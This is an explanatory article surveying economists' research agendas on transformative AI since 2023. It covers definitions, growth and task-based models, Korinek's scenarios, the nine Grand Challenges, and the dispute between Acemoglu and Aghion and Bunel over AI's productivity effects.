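# Economists' research agendas on transformative AI since 2023 and how the profession received them

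## What economists mean by transformative AI, and the tools they bring to it

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and much faster. Since late 2023, a group of economists has urged the rest of the profession to study it before it arrives. The group includes Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell of Stanford, and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. They have written research agendas, built growth models, organized conferences and, in July 2026, led a public statement. Other economists reply that the profession should study the AI that firms already use, or that the effects will be far smaller than the group thinks. The two sides disagree mostly about wages and growth, but they use the same few concepts, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT.

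### Effect, capability and growth

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker (now Coefficient Giving) that was about to make risks from AI a priority. He defined AI as transformative if it brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His longer definition gave more concrete tests. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Surveillance or autonomous weapons with effects on the same scale would count too. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research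 agenda from November 2024, adopted the short definition and added that the change must happen much faster than the earlier revolutions did.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by capability, as AI able to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, require only that it perform all cognitive tasks at the level of a skilled human, which excludes the physical work of plumbing or nursing. Under either definition, AI can be transformative without being AGI, and the reverse is also possible. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. It might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Conversely, an AGI could go unused because it costs too much or the law forbids its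 use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, preferred "transformative AI" because the older terms are vague and do not necessarily pick out what matters for society.

When economists put a number on transformative AI, they usually use economic growth of 30 percent a year. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) used "explosive growth" for a rate ten times higher, with a doubling every two to three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra went further and defined transformative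 AI itself by growth of 20 to 30 percent a year.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the later version of the draft agenda, sets a much lower threshold. According to a summary by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it requires total factor productivity (TFP, output per unit of labor and capital combined) to grow at at least three to five times its historical average rate. If TFP had been growing at 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent. An economy that AI had pushed to 6 or 7 percent growth could easily meet it while remaining far below 30 percent.

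The definition of transformative AI determines which questions remain open. Under Cotra's definition, it is true by construction, or very nearly so, that transformative AI would cause explosive growth, so the uncertainty is about whether such AI will ever exist. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead defines TAI by capability, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and acknowledges that this definition is "somewhat fuzzy". Explosive growth is then a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Trammell and Korinek's definition falls between these two. They call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own, and then show that growth accelerates sharply under almost any standard assumptions, so a skeptic who accepts their definition has already conceded most of the argument.

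Definitions based on the share of tasks AI can do have a different weakness. The investor Vinod Khosla's definition, for example, is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the list of human tasks changes as machines take over parts of it, and that people have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what they did in 1800. Karnofsky's test avoids this problem by using a fixed list, the jobs of 2016.

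### The basic concepts

Growth theory starts from a production function, an equation that gives output for any amount of capital (machines, buildings, software) and labor. TFP is the part of output that these inputs don't account for, which RAND, the policy research organization, describes as the "residual". If a bakery rearranges its kitchen and gets 10 percent more loaves from the same ovens and hours of work, its TFP has risen by 10 percent. If the owner buys more ovens instead, output per baker rises through capital deepening, and TFP need not change. Statisticians make the same calculation for a country. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, with weights of one third on capital and two thirds on labor, the inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth and TFP for the other 1.3.

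The labor share is the part of income that goes to workers. A bakery that adds $100 of value to its flour and pays $60 of that in wages has a labor share of 60 percent. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies both this share and the growth rate of output per person stay roughly constant over the long run. These "Kaldor facts" have held up well. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers spread. Much of the debate on TAI is about whether AI would break this pattern.

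If AI did this, it would be by changing the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms raise their ratio of machines to workers by 2 percent. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits output. Davidson gives the example of laptops. Giving a billion laptops to the workers who need them most raises output, but after ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing because there would be nobody left to use them. If AI could use the laptops too, that limit would disappear.

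A simple calculation shows how much depends on this elasticity. The standard formula is Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and ρ equals (elasticity − 1) / elasticity. In this example, capital and labor both start at one unit, then capital rises a hundredfold while labor stays fixed.

| Case | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at any elasticity | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
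| 100 times the capital, elasticity ½ | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 |
| 100 times the capital, perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 1% | 0.50 |

When machines and workers are complements, a hundredfold increase in machines less than doubles output, and nearly all the income goes to the scarce workers. When they are perfect substitutes, output rises fiftyfold and the wage stays the same. In the intermediate case, the labor share collapses while the wage more than quintuples, so a falling labor share does not by itself mean falling pay. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is no higher than one today, and they use TAI to mean whatever pushes it well above one.

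The last row also shows an odd consequence of defining TAI by TFP. In the simplest model with perfect substitutes, machines build more machines, and output grows as fast as the number of machines, even if no machine ever improves. Capital accounts for all of that growth. An economy of self-copying robots could therefore grow by 30 percent a year with TFP growth close to zero, and it would not meet the 2025 agenda's threshold for TAI.

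A single elasticity describes a whole economy only crudely, so since the late 1990s economists have often modeled the tasks within it. The task-based model, which Joseph Zeira began in 1998 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2016, treats output as the result of many tasks, each done by labor or by capital. Automation moves a task from labor to capital. For example, a law office might need ten tasks in equal measure and have ten people, one on each. If software takes over five of the tasks, two people can work on each of the other five, and the office can handle twice as many cases, provided it has enough computers for the automated tasks. If software takes over nine, all ten people can work on the last one, and output rises to ten times its original level. Up to this point automation has made human work more valuable. Once the tenth task is automated too, output depends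 only on the number of computers.

In the general version of the model, as Trammell and Korinek present it, output grows at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. This is one way to reconcile two centuries of automation with the Kaldor facts. The model also allows for new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that technology creates work as well as removing it, with web developers and data scientists as recent examples. Trammell and Korinek answer that human abilities are finite, so a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too.

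Economists also model how new ideas drive growth. A better recipe can serve every bakery at once, whereas an oven serves only one. The standard equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(−β) × L^λ, where A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. A λ below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the results, because they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated that ratio in 2020 at about one third, so 3 percent more researchers every year would sustain about 1 percent annual growth in technology.

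AI matters here because research depends on people, whose numbers grow slowly. Davidson describes a feedback loop that ran for most of history: new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. If AI could do research, new ideas would make it possible to run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

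### From cheap prediction to ChatGPT

Economists were asking whether growth could run away well before today's chatbots existed. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model with a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing cascade through the economy and growth accelerates sharply. The model implies two tests: near such a point, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be heading toward 100 percent. Productivity growth was slowing. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the paper, Nordhaus concluded that no singularity was near, meaning none before 2100. The tests are sensible, but they rely on national statistics, which would not show the effects of a technology still in the laboratory.

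The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organization that links academic economists, held a conference on AI in Toronto on September 13 and 14, 2017. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb organized it and edited the volume that followed in 2019. The main subject was narrow AI, software that did one task well, and especially prediction, such as whether a borrower will default or what a scan shows. Cheaper prediction is useful in many places, and economists could study it like any other input whose price was falling. Some papers were more ambitious. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the bureau's summary of the meeting, describes an essay by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern on AI as a new "method of invention" that might reshape research.

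Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modeled singularities and treated AI as the next stage of automation, after looms and steam engines. Their slides for the chapter extend the list to driverless cars, paralegals, pathologists and "maybe everyone?" In their account, growth is limited by William Baumol's "cost disease", in which work that is hard to improve, like playing a string quartet, takes up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth may therefore depend much less on what machines do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This idea, now called bottlenecks or weak links, is still the main economic argument against expecting explosive growth.

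The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the boldest remarks in Toronto. He said that he had not understood most of the first day's talks, and that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do. He described the brain as a computer made of meat and said "there is no magic there". He also disputed the computer scientist Yann LeCun's claim that people would always prefer emotional contact with other humans (Kahneman 2019, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*). He thought many old people would choose a friendly robot over their own children. Agrawal read parts of these remarks aloud at a conference on TAI in September 2025, and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call them "remarkably prescient" in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Kahneman was right about the direction of AI progress, but he asked his listeners to imagine AI in fifty years and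 offered no view on wages or growth.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when "a new chapter in this story began", according to a collection of essays edited by Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and two others (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2026). Its breadth was new to economists. One system could draft a contract, write code and summarize a medical paper, which did not fit well with a picture of AI as separate prediction tools. Past automation had fallen hardest on low-skilled work, but Trammell and Korinek note that an analysis of eleven groups of jobs found scientists and researchers the most exposed to language models, so the equation for ideas became as relevant as the one for production. Expectations of when general AI would arrive also moved earlier, with the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus going from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024.

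### How economics publishes

Most of the work on TAI exists as working papers, which economists circulate, cite and argue over long before a journal accepts them. The NBER's series is the best known, and each paper in it carries a notice that it is for discussion and has not been peer-reviewed. Authors often revise their papers after posting them. Trammell and Korinek posted their review of growth models in October 2023 and a substantially updated version in September 2025, so two people who cite it may have read different texts.

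Economists' careers depend on a few leading journals, which are slow. Nordhaus's paper came out as a working paper in 2015 and reached the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021, 22 months before ChatGPT was released. Conference volumes are quicker, and the 2017 papers were in print by May 2019. At an NBER conference, each paper has a discussant, an economist who criticizes it in public, and the volume prints the comments beside the paper. NBER rules bar policy recommendations, so contributors tend to lay out options without recommending one.

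The research agenda of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal grew out of a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. It circulated as a draft that November and became an NBER working paper in 2025, by which time it had nine "Grand Challenges". In 2026 it appeared in print in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

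## The case for studying transformative AI before it arrives

Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he switched to AI, as Cole recounts in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). In December 2023 he made the case for preparing early in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) magazine. He, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal later wrote an agenda that developed this case into a list of research questions.

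### Three scenarios

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) starts from a disagreement about whether the human brain limits how complex a task people can do. Some think there is no limit, so workers can always move on to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones. Others think the brain's capacity is finite, and that a machine matching it would leave workers nothing harder to move on to.

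Korinek described three scenarios instead of choosing between these views, and gave each a probability of more than 10 percent. Under "business as usual", AI automates some mental work, and the workers it displaces find jobs that are on average more productive. In the "baseline" scenario, AI improves gradually and reaches AGI in 20 years. In the "aggressive" scenario, it reaches AGI in five.

That threshold allows probabilities of 11, 11 and 78 percent, in any order, and none of the scenarios covers AGI arriving in 40 years. But AGI can't arrive on both timetables, so their probabilities add up, and Korinek committed himself to a chance of more than 20 percent that it would arrive by the end of 2043.

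Korinek therefore recommended planning for several scenarios at once, much as an investor unsure which stocks will do well holds a portfolio. He argued that governments should check how their policies would perform in each scenario and change the ones that fail. A pension system funded by taxes on wages, for example, might be sound under business as usual but run out of money under AGI. In a model he built with Donghyun Suh, output takes off in both AGI scenarios and wages eventually collapse. Korinek pointed out that both results occur because plentiful machines replace scarce workers, so it should be possible to compensate workers out of the gains. He suggested starting small, perhaps with a low basic income that a government could raise later. He also listed reasons why change might come more slowly than in the model, including regulation, chip shortages and a public preference for human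 priests and judges.

Korinek has since updated the scenarios. In JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), his slides for a training institute in Vienna, each scenario still has a probability above 10 percent, but the fast one now has AGI arriving within three to five years. In December 2025 the IMF held a scenario-planning exercise with his research initiative at the University of Virginia. The resulting note, IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* (2026), recommends treating AI as a "macro-critical transition" rather than an ordinary technology shock. By September 2026 Korinek was leading research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published a new set of scenarios that month. These scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, run only to 2030 and have no probabilities attached. Leaving out probabilities makes the scenarios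 easier to defend, but a government would need them to decide how much to spend on preparing.

### The argument from lead time

The case for starting research now, and not when the data come in, has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI will arrive within a decade or so.
2. If it does, the stakes are very large.
3. Institutions such as tax systems and safety nets adapt slowly.
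4. Good research takes years.

If all four are true, economists who wait will finish too late to be useful. In *Economists, mobilize* (2026), Joel Becker of METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, quotes a shorter version of this argument from his colleague Tom Cunningham, an economist. Cunningham puts the chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at more than 10 percent. He says this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should treat it as urgently as World War II or COVID.

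Agrawal and colleagues defend their conference volume as the study of a "non-zero probability scenario", but that is too weak a premise to justify the research, because asteroid strikes also have a non-zero probability. Cunningham's figure of 10 percent is specific enough to debate. Part of the evidence for it is the growth in inputs to AI. Korinek's 2024 summary of his research for the NBER reports that the compute used to train the best models had grown fourfold a year for 15 years, while better algorithms made each unit of compute about two and a half times more effective every year, for a combined increase of about tenfold a year. These figures don't show how much input it would take to automate every job. For that, advocates rely mostly on forecasts by AI researchers and the heads of AI companies.

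Company heads stand to gain from such forecasts, and the advocates also have ties to industry. Korinek works for Anthropic, though he had worked on the subject for years before joining. According to NBER disclosures, Agrawal is paid as director of a program for start-ups and owns shares in technology companies, and industry partly funds Brynjolfsson's lab at Stanford. These interests do not make the forecasts wrong. The premise is also modest. Rejecting it requires being at least 90 percent sure that AI will not reach this level within ten years, even though the median forecast on Metaculus moved by 30 years between 2020 and 2024. In July 2026, when hundreds of economists signed a statement calling for urgent preparation, Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, that it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next". This difficulty is as much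 a reason to doubt long timelines as short ones.

The premise about stakes is the strongest. Korinek observes that in a modern economy, labor is the scarce input that limits production, provides most people's income, and takes up most of adults' time. AI that could do all human work would disrupt all three. Economists who doubt that the stakes are large usually doubt that AI will become so capable, or expect something else to hold it back.

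Large stakes justify research only if research can improve the outcome, however, and the four premises don't address whether it can. The economist John Horton, quoted in Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), isn't sure that economists are "all that insightful about very big picture stuff". His example is that many of the best postwar economists predicted the Soviet Union's fate less well than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, a far-right American group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, argue in their 2024 draft that theory is most useful where there are no data, because it draws on regularities that held through earlier upheavals. This is true up to a point. Theory can show that wages depend on how easily machines replace workers, and so tell economists what to measure, but it can't by itself supply the predictions that Horton is worried about.

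The advocates mostly assume that institutions adapt slowly, and they have good examples. Pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits in the United States all depend on people having jobs, and changing that would take many separate laws. The US government did send payments to most households within weeks of the first COVID lockdowns, but it used an existing tax system and borrowed against the wages people would earn once they went back to work. A government whose citizens had permanently lost their wages would have to find another source of revenue, which takes much longer.

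The agenda appeared in print 32 months after the workshop it grew out of, nearly as long as the 36 months AGI could take to arrive in Korinek's fast scenario. Most of that time went to publishing rather than research, since anyone could read a draft after eight months. Korinek himself raises a more serious problem for the case for starting early. He expects AI to outdo economists at writing papers, perhaps when they have "only a handful of research projects left", and he suggests postponing some projects until better tools exist. If AI speeds up research just as research becomes urgent, the case for starting early depends much more on how long it takes to pass laws and build public agreement than on how long research takes.

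If transformative AI is 40 years away, the stakes are just as large, though a government that discounts the future would give them less weight. Institutions would still be slow and research would still take years, but neither would be a reason to start in 2026, because economists could start in 2050 with better data. There would still be a case for research on long commitments, such as education and pensions. A child who started school at five in 2023 will be 25 when Korinek's baseline scenario ends, and her pension will begin in the 2080s. There would also be a case for research that is useful in every scenario, such as work on how to measure the value of free digital services or on what happens to social insurance when people lose their jobs.

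Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the portfolio argument applies to economists as well as to governments. A 10 percent chance of the largest economic change in two centuries would justify many more researchers than the subject had in 2023. Moving most of the profession to the subject, as a war might justify, would require a higher probability or good reason to think that the work could not be done later.

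### The nine Grand Challenges

The November 2024 draft had 16 questions under eight headings, and treated the transition to the new economy as an issue that runs through all of them. In the version of September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the transition a ninth challenge and renamed "geopolitics" as "geoeconomics", the use of economic strength to influence other countries. The main argument remained the same. AI is improving faster than institutions, skills and economic models can adapt, and "in this growing gap lie the greatest risks of the coming decade", along with the greatest opportunities. Wladawsky-Berger lists the questions in the published version, of which these are examples:

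| Challenge | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | How can economists detect the early signs of a growth explosion? |
| Innovation | Where will TAI automate scientific discovery, and what will hold it back? |
| Income distribution | Will TAI displace most workers, or will demand for some kinds of labor rise? |
| Decision-making power | Will one AI system dominate, or a few similar ones, or a great many? |
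| Geoeconomics | How will TAI change the economics of deterrence and the balance of power? |
| Information | What would give people an incentive to produce useful, accurate information? |
| Safety and alignment | How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the economic benefits? |
| Meaning and well-being | Should work keep its importance once machines can do nearly all of it? |
| Transition | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment or the failure of vital systems? |

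These questions are of very different kinds. Economists could start studying the early signs of a growth explosion now, with existing data. Whether work should remain important is partly a question about values, so data alone cannot settle it. Several of the others are too broad to answer in a single paper, and someone has to narrow them first.

Economists can already look for early signs of a growth explosion. Nordhaus looked in statistics for the whole economy, where the signs would appear late. The 2024 draft proposes looking further up the supply chain, at the industries that make chips, robots and AI. A researcher might check whether AI developers are spending a rising share of their research budgets on compute rather than people. If that share rises even as compute gets cheaper, it suggests that compute can replace researchers fairly easily, which a feedback loop of AI improving AI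 would require. If the share falls instead, people are probably still the bottleneck. The draft cites a 2023 study by Tamay Besiroglu and others that found a rising capital share in AI research, but the share would also rise if researchers had simply discovered that larger models work better.

Economists studying income distribution have already asked a more practical question, namely which workers are both exposed to AI and badly placed to find other work. Manning and Aguirre, in a study that Agrawal and colleagues summarize, built an index of how well American workers could adapt and compared it with how exposed their jobs are. Exposed workers were more adaptable than average, but 7.2 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were highly exposed and had little capacity to adapt. A government could use this finding to decide whom to help first. The finding is most useful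 under business as usual, where there are other jobs to go to, and much less useful under full automation.

Even the challenge about meaning raises a question that ordinary empirical work could address. The draft notes that people who retire often become happier, while people who lose their jobs become less happy, although both groups have stopped working. A researcher could ask how much of the difference comes from money, from having chosen to stop, and from what other people expect of someone that age. Comparing voluntary retirees with people pushed into early retirement on the same income would help separate the effect of choice from that of money. The answer would matter for unemployment policy even if transformative AI never arrived.

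### Indicators and methods

To find out which of his scenarios was coming true, Korinek proposed in 2023 that governments watch AI's scores on tests, investment in AI, its adoption by firms and, last, statistics on productivity and jobs. The 2024 draft expands this to seven groups of indicators:

- inputs to AI, such as compute, researchers, energy and raw materials
- technology, meaning what AI and robots can do and how easily they replace labor
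- output, including productivity, growth, wages and employment
- financial markets, including share prices, energy prices and interest rates
- industries, in particular how fast new ones appear and old firms fail
- distribution, measured by the labor share and by inequality of incomes
- international gaps, such as changes in the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports

Its authors do not expect any one of these to mark the moment when transformative AI arrives.

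The earliest indicators are also the hardest to interpret. Spending on chips can rise for years before AI changes how most people work, but it reflects only investors' hopes. Productivity statistics are much closer to what matters, but they arrive much later. Interest rates are attractive because they reflect expectations about the future and change every day. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so a coming boom should raise long-term rates. But inflation and government deficits also raise them.

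Output is also hard to measure, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts things at the price people pay. If a free AI tutor replaces a human one who charged $40 an hour, GDP falls, even if the pupil learns more. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz call this kind of mismeasurement the "AI measurement gap" in their chapter of the NBER volume. The draft proposes very large online experiments to measure how much a free service is worth to people, for instance by offering them money to give it up.

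Imas, who is developing a research program on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, released its first paper, *The Economics of Intelligence*, with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg in November 2026. They distinguish competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of many AI agents to work together. Imas argues that the economy has changed so little because firms are organizations, and a single clever agent does not replace an organization. On this account, the big changes may come from better coordination, which most tests do not measure and the draft's list also leaves out. The paper predicts that AI will affect wages before it affects employment or market structure, so an economist who watches only the unemployment rate would notice the effects late.

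The draft begins with theory, because there are no data on an economy with transformative AI. It then proposes a public "dashboard" that would use current indicators to keep the forecasts of several growth models up to date. Anthropic's scenario explorer, a related tool, lets users compare what different assumptions about AI imply for growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030.

Economists already measure how exposed jobs are to AI by examining their tasks. One analysis covered more than 18,000 tasks and found that GPT-4 could significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19 percent of American jobs. The draft suggests extending this method to hundreds of millions of job advertisements and résumés to pick up new tasks as they appear. The extended method would still measure what AI could do, which may differ greatly from what firms use it for.

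The most unusual proposal is to fill a simulated economy with thousands or millions of AI agents that stand in for people and test policies on them. A researcher could introduce a basic income in one copy of the economy, leave it out of another and compare the two. This would be cheap and fast, but the agents learn how people behave from what people have written, nearly all of it in societies where adults work for a living. They might imitate today's consumers quite well but be wrong about people who no longer need jobs, and nobody could check their accuracy until such people existed.

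### How much of the agenda economists have filled in

Cunningham sides with the advocates, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) lists him as an organizer of the July 2026 statement. But he complained that the agenda lists good questions and cites few papers. This was a fair description of the field at the time. In October 2025, Cunningham (2025) knew of only two "very concrete" economic forecasts for AGI. One was Korinek and Suh's model, and the other was a forecast from the research group Epoch AI in which full automation arrives in 2034, after world output has grown tenfold. He noted that most academic forecasts assumed AI would stop improving.

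A year later there was much more research to cite, but it was spread unevenly over the nine challenges. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the field and confirms that growth had the deepest literature. On safety, it describes Charles Jones's analysis of how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. It also covers a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it is best for society to adopt a transformative technology gradually, because its harms are uncertain and the firms that adopt it don't bear all of them.

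The NBER volume filled several gaps. On innovation, Benjamin Jones examined how experiments, regulators and slow human adoption would limit what unlimited AI intelligence could achieve. On power, Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig took up Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and asked what happens if AI can. On information, Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet used a model to argue that if AI passes on every discovery at once, nobody can profit from making one, and people may stop looking. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton found that countries that import AI could suffer both job losses and high prices charged by a foreign monopolist. Their study comes closest to geoeconomics, but none of the volume's sixteen studies is about deterrence, military alliances or cyber warfare, so this part of the agenda remains largely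 unstudied.

Fewer people work on the subject than the number of publications suggests. Volume 2 of the *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford essay series, added 21 essays in December 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger. McCourt's press release, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*, names Korinek and Lee Lockwood on public finance, Betsey Stevenson on the meaning of work, and Agrawal and Joshua Gans on a sudden supply of machine "genius", but all five also wrote for the NBER volume. Most of the new work is also theoretical. Brynjolfsson asked the NBER authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the technology exists, so their results describe what would follow from transformative AI and are not evidence that it is coming.

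Becker wants economists to work out first how long it will be before AI can greatly speed up AI research, then how soon something like superintelligence would follow, and only then what governments should do. None of the nine challenges is directly about when transformative AI will arrive. Becker thinks newcomers could make important contributions quickly because "the field is shallow", and he recommends randomized trials of AI on real technical work and repeated surveys of the people who do it. Researchers would have to use existing AI systems for both, although Becker dismisses most studies of "yesterday's AI" as "very much not first-order".

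## The case for studying the AI that exists

A big advantage of studying what Becker calls "yesterday's AI" is that economists have data on it. A researcher can test a hypothesis by giving a chatbot to half the workers in an office and comparing them with the other half, which she can't do with a system that doesn't exist yet.

The best-known work of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who helped develop the task-based model. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he used that model to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity within ten years. He was responding to some very large forecasts, such as Goldman Sachs's 2023 prediction that AI would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. Acemoglu's paper, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, puts the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at 0.5 to 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

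### Acemoglu's calculation

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, from 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. If bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of a bakery's costs and software makes bookkeeping 14 percent cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 0.7 percent. Acemoglu needed the same two numbers for the whole economy, and he estimated them in four steps.

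1. Tyna Eloundou and co-authors had asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI could do, allowing for software that developers might soon build on top of existing models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if the answer was more than half. Weighted by wages, exposed work came to 20 percent of the total, and he took this to be its share of GDP.
2. Firms will use AI only where it pays. Maja Svanberg and co-authors had studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and Acemoglu took from them an estimate that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks within ten years. Applying this to all exposed tasks gives 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of GDP.
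3. For the saving per task he averaged two experiments. Office workers with ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved problems 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent of labor costs. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of value added in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.
4. The product, 0.046 × 0.144, is 0.66 percent over ten years, or between 0.06 and 0.07 percentage points a year.

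In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, 0.66 percent is about $200 billion, and Acemoglu calls a gain of this size "far from trivial". But he thinks the figure is probably lower. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to measure. Diagnosing an illness or advising a client depends much more on context, and AI has to learn such work mostly by imitating people. Acemoglu estimated that 73 percent of exposed work is easy, and guessed that AI would save only 7 percent of labor costs on the rest, half the customer-service figure. That lowers the total to 0.53 percent.

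Acemoglu estimates that GDP would rise by about 1 percent over the decade, somewhat more than TFP, because firms would also invest. With an investment boom, the increase could reach 1.56 percent. He expects AI to widen wage inequality less than robots and earlier software did, because exposure to AI is spread more evenly across workers. But he also expects owners of capital to gain more than workers.

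The 23 percent is probably the weakest number. It comes from image-analysis software, and Acemoglu applied it to software used for writing, coding and answering questions. He admits that this is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no other source. He also left out new tasks and faster scientific progress. He writes that a rapid transformation of the economy "cannot be completely ruled out", but he does not address one in the paper. His result can't be evidence that transformative AI is not coming, because he assumed from the start that it wasn't, much as the contributors to the NBER volume assumed that it was.

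### Changing the inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one produce a very large disagreement about the result. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu and got 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times his figure. The table compares their inputs with his and adds some variations.

| Assumptions | Exposed share | Profitable share | Labor saving | Labor share | TFP gain over ten years |
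|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, baseline | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu, adding an experiment on programmers | 20% | 23% | 36% | 53.5% | 0.89% |
| Acemoglu, with AI costs falling quickly | 20% | 30% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.87% |
| Illustration: exposed share doubles | 40% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 1.3% |
| Illustration: labor saving triples | 20% | 23% | 81% | 53.5% | 2.0% |
| Illustration: all exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 100% | 27% | 53.5% | 2.9% |
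| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

If a much better AI tripled the saving on each task but firms used it for the same 4.6 percent of the economy, the gain would rise only to 2 percent. Very large effects also require AI to spread to many more tasks. The formula is less reliable for larger changes, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small ones. If AI could profitably do every task and save all the labor, the formula would give a one-time gain of 53.5 percent, whereas in models of full automation output can keep growing for as long as machines build more machines.

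Aghion and Bunel change the exposed share most, setting it at 60 percent. That figure comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. It is also their most doubtful input, because a job can require abilities that AI has even if AI would speed up little of the work. They then apply a saving measured on tasks that suited AI well to all of that 60 percent. With 20 percent exposure and their other inputs unchanged, the gain would be 2.3 percent.

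Aghion and Bunel are more convincing on profitability. They argue that the 23 percent figure covers only what would be profitable to automate at today's costs, so using it for a whole decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years. Acemoglu knew of the 22 percent figure, but he argues that automating a task also takes programming and data, which do not get cheaper at the same rate, and he considers even a 10 percent annual fall in the total cost "quite aggressive". They also disagree about which result to use from the customer-service experiment. Acemoglu uses an average improvement of 14 percent, while Aghion and Bunel treat that as the first month's result and use the 25 percent that workers reached later.

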